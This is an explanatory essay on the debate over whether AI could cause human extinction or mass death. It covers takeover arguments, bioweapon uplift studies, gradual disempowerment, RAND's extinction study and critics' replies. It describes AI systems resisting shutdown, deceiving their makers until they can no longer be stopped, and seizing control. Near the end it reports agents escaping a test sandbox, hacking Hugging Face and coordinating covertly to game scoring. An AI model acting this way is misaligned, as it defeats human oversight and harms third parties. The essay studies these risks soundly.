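# Human extinction and mass death from AI: why the danger is called remote, and the case for taking it seriously

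## What is being feared, and in what sense is it called remote?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers think future AI systems could kill all or a large share of humanity, either because people use them as weapons or because people lose control of them. Others call the danger speculative and remote. The disagreement is older than the AI industry. In a 1951 BBC radio talk, Alan Turing discussed machines that might surpass us, and for decades afterward the subject was debated mostly by mathematicians, philosophers and novelists. It became a political question in the 2020s, when some of the people building the most capable systems began to warn of the danger themselves.

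The fear of human extinction from AI reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in posts on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of more than 150 million views by 10 September.

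Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that studies how to make AI systems pursue their makers' intended aims, replied publicly that Coxon was right. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes his reply, in which he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He also judged the risk from present models low, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for ensuring that a far more capable system pursues its makers' aims.

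The next day the BBC's *Newsnight* put Hubinger's figure to Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning. Hinton answered that a 10 per cent chance "seems not an unreasonable estimate to me". Most headlines reported only that, but NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* also quotes his next sentence, "But nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate." He also thought it "very foolish" to assume that the risk was as low as 1 per cent.

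In reply, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies' claims about their products, complained of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a doom loop. Ball argued in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry had imposed the story on everyone else. Serazio argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that talk of extinction advertises the product's power.

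Coxon had anticipated the charge of salesmanship, telling the news site Axios that he had left two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares, so he gained nothing by inflating the company's value. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* adds that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but feared what the pressure to race would do later. Marcus accepts that at least some people at these companies are sincere, but doubts that they know much about how the world works outside their technical field.

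Coxon and Hubinger made different claims, which press coverage tended to merge. Coxon reported what other people believed about the period up to about 2030, while Hubinger gave his own probability for the period up to about 2036. Both were talking about systems that do not exist yet. "Right now there's no risk of extinction," Coxon told CNN, as quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Showing that today's models could not kill everyone therefore doesn't contradict either man.

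### Extinction, mass death and existential catastrophe

Extinction means the death of every human being. Mass death means the death of a large share of humanity. Forecasting studies often set the threshold at 10 per cent within a few years, or more than 800 million people at today's population. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as an irreversible loss of control over its own future.

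Any disaster that kills everyone also kills a tenth of humanity, so extinction can never be the more probable of the two:

P(extinction) ≤ P(mass death)

Mass death from AI may be much more likely than extinction, because a pandemic or a war that killed hundreds of millions would still leave survivors in isolated places. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone sees a 5 per cent chance of mass death from AI this century and thinks one such disaster in ten would kill everybody. That puts the chance of extinction at 0.5 per cent. Someone who considers 0.5 per cent too small to worry about may still take 5 per cent seriously, and the argument that a few people would always survive does not lower the probability of mass death.

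The number of deaths alone does not determine whether an event is an existential catastrophe. An engineered virus that killed a billion people would cause mass death, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation then recovered. If AI systems took permanent control of the world's governments and economies, that would be an existential catastrophe even if they left everyone alive. People in the field use the half-joking term p(doom) for a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, so the figure can include futures in which nobody dies.

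Public estimates often leave the outcome vague. Hubinger wrote of killing all humans, while his colleague Samuel Marks wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke in 2025 of a 25 per cent chance that things go very badly, as the Greek news site Dnews recalls in *Πώς θα μπορούσε η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη να μας αφανίσει;* ("How could artificial intelligence wipe us out?"). These are not three estimates of the same quantity, because they describe different outcomes.

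Four more terms describe how such a disaster might come about. Superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for instance by a group that uses it to help design a virus. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. The feared end point of misalignment is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes.

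Misalignment is the least intuitive of these because it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Hinton's explanation, which is based on subgoals, the intermediate aims a system adopts on the way to the goal it has been given. A system with a harmless goal "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". "Want" is shorthand here, since Hinton's point requires only that the system select whatever actions bring the goal closer and that people are sometimes an obstacle to it.

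### A short history of the warning

Turing (1951), in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, told BBC listeners that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us, which he said nobody worries about because we have lived beside them for so long without their growing much cleverer. He considered the machine a closer danger, "remote but not astronomically remote", and almost certain to arrive within the next thousand years if it arrived at all. He thought it would humble our species. He did not mention mass killing, though in another lecture of about the same date he expected machines eventually "to take control". Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called the passages "comic-strip stuff" in 2004, and scholars still disagree about how earnestly Turing meant them.

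The mathematician Norbert Wiener described a mechanism for this danger, now called misalignment, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagined a machine that learns to play a war game. If the rules for winning do not match what the country actually wants, the machine may achieve a "nominal victory on points" at the cost of everything its owners care about, including national survival.

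In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that machine intelligence could increase rapidly. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Hubinger's stated worry in 2026, superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves, follows the same argument.

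The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined these ideas into a single argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He also argued that a system with the wrong aims might behave well until humans could no longer stop it. If he is right, good behaviour in tests is less reassuring than it seems.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories said that governments and companies should make it "a global priority" to lower the chance that AI wipes out humanity, and ranked the danger with nuclear war and pandemics. The hundreds of signatories included Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers kept the statement short because they wanted broad agreement. It gives no probability, date or mechanism, so a signature reveals little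 about how likely or how near the signatory thought the danger was. Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected that some of the people raising the alarm had themselves invested billions of dollars in the technology.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, stated the fear bluntly in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In October of that year, hundreds of public figures, including several Nobel laureates, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. As Ball points out, the claims of September 2026 were not new. The timescale had shortened, from the millennium Turing spoke of to Hubinger's ten years.

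### Four senses of "remote"

When Turing called the danger remote, he meant that it was far off in time. Later critics have also used the word, or similar ones, to mean that the danger is improbable, that there is no good evidence for it, or that people could easily prevent it. All four claims are reasons to worry less, and one speaker often makes several at once, but they are separate claims and different evidence bears on each.

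Marcus makes the claim about time when he denies that machines are trying to take over the world, "at least not at present nor anytime soon". He grants in the same sentence that superintelligent machines will presumably exist eventually. His claim depends on the pace of AI progress, and evidence about that pace has greatly changed some people's estimates. Hinton first expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now expects it in perhaps 10 or fewer, according to a Business Insider report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Tech), in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). Although he had become more confident that the danger was close, he insisted in the same interview that nobody knows how to calculate its probability.

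Calling these fears "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" is a claim about probability. It could be true even if superintelligence arrived next year, since a very capable system might have no tendency to harm anyone, or might try and fail. But a probability means little without a time period. A danger with a constant 1 in 1,000 chance each year has about a 1 per cent chance of occurring over a decade, about 10 per cent over a century, and 63 per cent over Turing's thousand years. Two people who agree on the annual chance may therefore disagree about whether to call the danger improbable or likely, because they have different periods in mind.

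Some critics object to the lack of evidence. Marcus writes that, even if one grants machines both the motive and the intelligence, somebody still has to explain how the whole species would die, and that he has "never, ever seen anyone from that world address that latter question" with sophistication. Ball objects that journalists trusted the estimates because insiders had made them. If Marcus and Ball are right, the estimates deserve little confidence, but that doesn't show that the true probability is small. Hinton starts from much the same ignorance and concludes that nobody is entitled to assume the probability is 1 per cent. Much of the disagreement is about whether, when nobody can measure the risk, the burden of proof lies with those who predict an unprecedented event or with those who propose to build an unprecedented machine.

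The idea that people could simply prevent the disaster also goes back to the 1951 broadcast, in which Turing considered keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". His nephew, Sir John Dermot Turing, rejects this idea in Information Age's *Alan Turing’s nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence*. Once a system can spread itself across the internet, he says, there is "no possibility of sticking it in a Faraday cage, pulling the plug out" or anything similar (a Faraday cage is a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals). His reply assumes a system that can copy itself and find computers to run on. Turning off the power would work against a program confined to one building. But even a cheap and effective remedy protects nobody until someone applies it. James Lind showed in 1747 that citrus fruit cured scurvy, but the British navy did not routinely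 issue lemon juice until 1795.

How soon something might happen doesn't determine how likely it is. A given lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, even if the draw is only hours away. The growing brightness of the Sun will almost certainly make the Earth uninhabitable, but not for a billion years or so. Similarly, a person could expect superintelligence by 2030 and think extinction very unlikely, because they trust engineers to keep such systems under control. Another could expect superintelligence in 2200 and think extinction more likely than not. News of faster progress should worry the first person only to the extent that it leaves the engineers less time.

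## How could AI kill a large part of humanity, or all of it?

Most of the scenarios that worry researchers fall into four groups. An AI system could take over against its makers' wishes. People could use AI to build weapons, above all a virus. AI could unintentionally set off a war or a breakdown of vital services. Or people could gradually hand control of their societies to machines and then find they couldn't take it back. Each scenario requires several steps to all happen, so it can't be more probable than its least probable step.

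### Takeover by a misaligned superintelligence

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the usual argument for this scenario before turning to its critics. The argument starts from how hard it is to say exactly what one wants. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. Wiener's war-game machine would fail its owners in the same way. Developers of today's systems face a further problem. They train a system by rewarding good behaviour rather than writing its aims into its code, and they cannot yet reliably check which aims the training has produced.

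The next step is the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom developed from earlier work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The thesis is that systems with very different final goals would share many of the same subgoals, or instrumental goals: staying switched on, acquiring resources, becoming more capable, and keeping their final goals unchanged. A system built to prove theorems and a system built to sell insurance would both fail if someone turned them off, so both have a reason to prevent it, even without an instinct for survival. Hinton's remark about subgoals that involve getting rid of people applies the same thesis.

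The thesis is about which actions are useful, and it does not show that every capable system will seek power. A system would do so only if it planned far ahead, had a goal open-ended enough that more power kept helping, and had no other aim that ruled out taking it. A chess program does not seek power, because it considers only moves on the board. The concern is about agents, systems that carry out long tasks in the world with little supervision.

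Suppose such a system exists and its makers notice that something is wrong. They will try to shut it down or change its aims. Either step would stop it from reaching its goal, so it has reason to resist. Bostrom warned that a system that can foresee this might behave well until it could resist successfully. The scenario continues only if the makers miss the fault while they can still correct it, or see it and carry on anyway, perhaps because a competitor is close behind. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema, argues that there would be several natural points at which people could intervene.

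Finally, the system must be able to win. It would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. Good's intelligence explosion could produce such a lead if it happened too fast for anyone to react. Swoboda and colleagues list what the system could then do better than people, including planning, persuasion and finding unknown weaknesses in complex systems. But it would also need money, computers, factories and either robots or people willing to work for it, because intelligence alone cannot move anything in the physical world.

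The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's AI systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios also cites recent cases in which AI agents acted maliciously without human direction, so some of these abilities already exist in an early form.

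### Engineered pandemics and other misuse

An AI that is neither superintelligent nor misaligned could still cause mass death if it obeys someone who wants to kill. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* gives examples that include an extinction-level war fought with AI that does what its users intend, and terrorists who use automated research to develop new weapons quickly and in secret.

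Engineered pandemics get the most attention because a virus copies itself. Killing ten times as many people with a bomb or a poison takes roughly ten times as much of it, but a small group that released a contagious virus would not face that limit. Several things would still have to happen for AI to help cause such a pandemic. Somebody must want to kill indiscriminately on a huge scale. AI must supply knowledge that they lack and could not easily get elsewhere. They must obtain the materials and do the laboratory work without anyone stopping them, and the virus must spread faster than health authorities can contain it.

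Swoboda and colleagues say AI could affect this chain in two ways. It could help experts design something worse than nature has produced, and it could give many more people expert knowledge. For the first, they cite a 2022 experiment in which Urbina and colleagues repurposed a system for designing medicines. It proposed thousands of potential chemical weapons, though only as designs on a computer. The risk from the second depends on how much skilled work a person with good instructions would still have to do to make a working weapon. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s and still failed to make an effective biological weapon.

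The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to work out for themselves which materials to request. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading mid-2025 language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

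Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The group with models did somewhat better on the intermediate steps, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 that the researchers tracked. In that group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. Both groups nevertheless named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models gave useful instructions for routine procedures but often made mistakes when a task required them to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials.

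Only nine people finished, so the trial could not measure the effect precisely. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that language models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into virologists, but the range includes a doubling of success rates. Developers have released much stronger models since. The trial also tested beginners who were copying something known, so it has little bearing on what AI could do for a trained virologist, a government programme or a group trying to create something new.

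Five people in the control group, with almost no experience, got through the whole sequence in eight weeks using only a laboratory and the internet. Many assessments of this risk rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier, meaning the practical skill that people learn at the bench and can't get from a text. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that this reliance creates a false sense of security. One of its examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. Making explosives is different from making viruses, and a 93 per cent failure rate shows that tacit knowledge still matters a good deal. But a barrier that stops most people is less reassuring when a single success could start a pandemic.

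### Wars and breakdowns that nobody intended

AI could also contribute to mass death without a hostile machine or a human plan to kill. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* describes AI systems entering cyber operations, military decision-making and the arrangements that keep nuclear powers from attacking each other. For that to cause a disaster, one of these systems, or someone using one, would have to create a false picture of events. Leaders would have to believe it, act before they could check it, and fail to stop the escalation.

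Marcus himself has described a chain of this kind. In Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, he imagines people using AI to manipulate financial markets and Americans wrongly blaming Russia for the mayhem, until the quarrel "winds up in nuclear war or something like that". He added that he did not know whether anything could lead to extinction. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, have also looked at whether AI will cause war. A RAND newsletter sums up their view as being that there are possible pathways to war, but none worth losing sleep over.

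AI could also kill people by disrupting infrastructure. In one scenario that RAND has used to study a crisis, an AI system controls robots, drones, and the control systems for water and power. A power cut of a few hours kills few people. To cause mass death, an outage would have to cover a very large area and last for months, so that water treatment, hospitals and food deliveries all failed and nobody could repair the grid in time. Smaller disasters would require much less disruption. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that Marcus expects AI to cause deaths and thinks that letting AI companies regulate themselves leaves infrastructure vulnerable.

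These chains of events require only familiar human failings and imperfect machines, which makes them easier to believe than a takeover. They are also the least likely to end in extinction, because wars and blackouts leave survivors and nobody in these scenarios is trying to kill them.

### Gradual loss of human influence

The fourth family involves no attack or single disaster. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because economies and governments depend on people. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always held. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. Even cruel governments have needed soldiers, workers and taxpayers, so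 they could not let all of them starve.

If AI systems did nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, that second reason would disappear. A firm that insisted on keeping human managers would lose business to competitors that didn't. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of human influence in one area to speed up its loss in others, because companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion. That is their answer to the objection that people would notice and stop the process. No AI system in this account has to deceive anyone or seize power.

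Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, through share ownership or state payments, but they no longer decide what the economy is for. This outcome need not kill anyone. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet their basic needs, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because nobody maintains the supply chains that feed them. This could lead to mass death, and possibly extinction. It requires both the loss of wages and the failure of every arrangement that might replace them, including pensions, public ownership and the vote. The step from relative to absolute disempowerment is the least certain part of the argument, because a very rich economy could feed everyone with a tiny fraction of its output. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that nothing would guarantee that it did.

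The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh drew a related contrast between decisive and accumulative catastrophes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive catastrophe happens suddenly, as in a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms weaken society's resilience until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. The Debrief reports that she sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route is less likely. She also said that the hypothesis needed more support.

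*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes both Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's scenarios as gradual loss of control. Kasirzadeh's ends in a visible breakdown, while in Kulveit's, growth could remain high and every institution could appear to be working. Both assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their place in society, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies in accounts of this type. It is less safe in Kasirzadeh's version, because a society that is losing its resilience may also struggle to keep building chips and power stations.

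### RAND's attempt to find a way to kill everyone

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether AI could cause the death of every human being. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led it, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began as sceptics. They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread, and then tried to disprove this. They examined only whether an AI system could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try, and did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

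Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies catastrophic risks, explains in *Extinction of the human species* that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. Vermeer's team thought that a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. To leave only 5,000, it would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million.

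The team examined three pathways. The first was nuclear war, which AI might cause if a government gave it a role in launch decisions, if it deceived the people who make those decisions, or if it gained control of the weapons without authorisation. The researchers found no plausible way for such a war to cause extinction. Even if all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads exploded, they would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and they could not contaminate all the farmland. An enormous number of people would die, but some would probably survive.

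Disease was harder to dismiss. Vermeer writes that a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to kill nearly everyone who caught them. But isolated communities would avoid infection by cutting themselves off as soon as they saw what was happening, so an AI system would have to reach and kill them by other means. According to the study, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but could not rule it out.

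The third pathway was environmental. The team thought ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries or longer. Releasing a smaller weight of them than the plastic people make each year could leave the Earth uninhabitable. The researchers called this a true extinction threat and said it might refute their hypothesis. They were less sure what AI would add, since somebody would have to make the gases on a vast scale and hide the production from the rest of the world.

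In all three cases the team concluded that extinction was not plausible unless someone or something was deliberately trying to bring it about. An AI system would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the relevant physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to succeed;
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it had died.

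The last of these is necessary because data centres need electricity, spare parts and repair crews, so a system that killed its maintainers too early would also shut itself down. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He opposes halting AI development over this risk because he thinks the benefits are too great to give up for such an uncertain danger.

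The study also allowed for combinations of threats. A disease that left some survivors could still lead to extinction if another weapon killed them, and a small, impoverished population might die out in the next natural disaster. Assessing each pathway separately is therefore less reassuring, and extinction might sometimes come long after mass death.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND had the order of events wrong. An AI system could gain control first and cause extinction later, by any method and at any pace. Conquerors rarely begin by killing everybody. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. The example is imperfect, because the Dutch expected to survive their surrender, and people facing extermination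 would have less reason to give up. But the point about order is sound, since two of RAND's obstacles, secrecy and access to physical systems, would largely disappear once a system was in charge.

### The dispute over the last step

Marcus objects to this last step, from a hostile superintelligence to total annihilation. He complains that nobody has explained how the whole species would die, even if nobody could unplug the machines. He calls Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the best attempt he has seen, but finds its account of the extinction itself weak and unconvincing. He says such writers underrate human beings and know nothing about how wars work, although they are describing a war between people and machines.

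Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people can expect to lose to a stronger player without foreseeing its winning move. An amateur playing the best chess program can be almost certain that he will lose, though he would have to be as good as the program to say how. On this view, people can't name the exact method of extinction because only a superintelligence could think of it, and any method they do propose will be cruder than the real one. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the detailed takeover story in their book as an illustration rather than a forecast.

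That human experts haven't found a workable plan is weak evidence that none exists, and the evidence gets weaker the further an AI surpasses them. RAND's researchers looked at three pathways because people already feared them, but a superintelligence would not be limited to those three.

But people trust a chess program to win because it has won a huge number of games, under fixed rules and from an equal start. A contest between humanity and a superintelligence would have no such record, no fixed rules and no equal start. Greater intelligence also does not win every game. A child who has learned the right moves at noughts and crosses can always draw against a perfect opponent, because the game is too simple for greater skill to help. A grandmaster who starts without a queen and both rooks may lose to a decent club player. So the outcome depends on how much greater intelligence helps in the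 real world and on what each side starts with, and the chess comparison gives no information about either. People would start with the factories, the armies and the power supply, unless they had already handed those over.

The comparison also assumes that there is a contest and that losing it means death. A chess program is built to checkmate its opponent, but an AI system that had won control would kill everyone only if its aims gave it a reason to. Instrumental convergence suggests two possible reasons. People might remain a threat because they could build a rival system, and they use land and energy that would serve other goals. Neither reason is certain to apply. A system that still needed people to run its power stations would have a reason to keep them alive, and one that could do without them might judge survivors in remote places too harmless to pursue.

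Marcus's demand is reasonable if the claim is that extinction is nearly certain, as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book implies. Anyone who claims this has to show that the alternatives are improbable, and they can't show it by appealing to a stronger player's unknown moves. But the demand is too strict for the weaker claim that extinction is a real possibility. Vermeer's team set out to show that nobody could describe a conclusive threat, and ended up with one pathway they could not rule out and another they thought could kill everyone.

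## Why do critics call these scenarios fanciful?

Marcus attacks the last step of the takeover story, but other critics think the story goes wrong much earlier. Some say it depends on a muddled idea of intelligence, or that nobody has observed anything to support the story. Others say people would simply stop such a machine, or that the AI industry invented the story and profits from it. Critics also complain that the danger is too far off, that it distracts from present harms and that earlier prophecies of doom failed, but those complaints would apply even if the scenario made perfect sense.

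### Intelligence, power and the wish to dominate

On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, challenged Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, to a public debate about extinction from AI. Pinker declined because he thinks such debates are a spectator sport. He replied instead with *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), which called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous". His first example was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything within reach into them, including human bodies.

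In November, Pinker (2026) took up a more detailed story in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which begins with the extinction ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped write. In that ending, a superintelligent system seems safe, cures most diseases and ends poverty. When people get in the way of its factories and solar panels, it secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors in bunkers and submarines. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three.

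Pinker first claims that intelligence is not a single quantity. Alexander, replying to the September letter, quotes him as saying that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to AI and ends in omniscience. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* similarly criticizes forecasts that extend a line from one AI model to the next. One such forecast ranked OpenAI's GPT-2 as a preschooler and GPT-4 as a "smart high schooler". Such a line is meaningful only if equal steps along it are equal amounts of intelligence, which nobody has shown.

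Alexander thinks his argument needs no single scale of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, he writes, and if later models keep improving, they will eventually exceed people. He cites a spoof paper from 2017 which argued that machines can never be larger than humans because size is not a single quantity either, since a snake, for example, is long but not tall. A cruise ship is still bigger than a person because it is longer, taller, wider and heavier. Similarly, an AI that did better than people at every task that mattered in a conflict would have the advantage, even if nobody could combine its scores into one number.

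He also cites evidence that the abilities of AI systems rise together. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. A model that scores well on grammar therefore tends to score well on programming too. But developers have built these models in broadly similar ways, so the result may not hold for systems built differently. It also covers only the skills tested, which don't include running a government or winning a war.

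Alexander also cites past predictions. In 2022 Marcus pointed out that GPT-3 could not say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then one more. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures, but Pinker did not. GPT-4 could answer the question correctly. In 2023 Pinker still wrote of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". The Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home) reports in *哈佛大学心理学家* ("Harvard psychologist") that he has since admitted underestimating how capable language models would become.

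A good record so far does not settle how much further AI will improve. Alexander grants that improvement will eventually level off, and says that nobody has a compelling reason to expect this just below human level, but that is not a reason to expect it far above human level. AI systems are still better than people at some things and worse at others, so his conclusion requires even their weakest skills to keep improving until they pass ours. Pinker's point about observation also holds. A system that designed a new virus could not be sure how it would spread without testing it, and tests take time, need equipment and may attract attention. The need for testing would slow a takeover and give people more chances to notice it, though it would not make one impossible.

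Intelligence might also bring less power than the scenarios assume. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, points out that physicists don't run the world. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept his government's authority, not because he is smarter than all of them. One reader replied that a single AI is already a group, since it can copy itself and the copies can share what they learn. Patel expects automated firms to beat everyone else through ordinary commercial competition, which is closer to Kulveit's gradual disempowerment than to a takeover by one very intelligent machine.

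Pinker's second claim is that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. In an earlier debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Evolution gave some animals that drive because it helped them breed, and language models have no such history. Readers commenting on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* objected that he had missed instrumental convergence, the thesis that power is useful for almost any goal. A company, for example, can buy up its rivals just to make more money.

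The paperclip example, as IT之家 explains, also assumes a system that pursues only one goal. This is a better objection, because today's developers train their models to do many things and respect many limits, and a system with several aims might give up some paperclips to avoid harming anyone. So Pinker is right that intelligence alone does not make a machine dangerous. The argument for takeover depends instead on whether training can produce a capable system that ignores the limits its makers set, which we can find out only by observing how real systems behave.

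### What anyone has observed

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, has argued that AI may already have reached something like general human intelligence. But in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk, he called extinction from AI a "made-up risk" and compared it to the chance that aliens land tomorrow. He said biological and nuclear war are different because they are already here and people understand them. He thinks people fear AI mainly because films have shown them murderous robots for years.

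Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* also traces the takeover scenario to science fiction and calls it "not supported by any realistic understanding of the technology". It argues that the claim becomes much more plausible when "destroy humanity" is replaced with "save humanity". For example, someone could use AI to design a deadly virus, but others could use it to design a vaccine. That is a fair reminder of what people would lose by giving up AI. But the two possibilities do not cancel out, because a vaccine has to be made and given to billions of people, while a contagious virus spreads by itself.

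No one can observe human extinction in advance, but critics can reasonably demand evidence for each step of the argument, starting with the claim that AI systems will do harmful things nobody told them to do. A July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an online hub where developers share AI models and tools, provided some of that evidence.

OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, inside a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Between 11 and 13 July the agents got out and attacked Hugging Face. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that they also hacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) says in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that on 20 July it identified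 its own agents as the likely attackers.

In August, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI agents, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI / Hugging Face incident*. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Mounk described the agents as searching for solutions and hints, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

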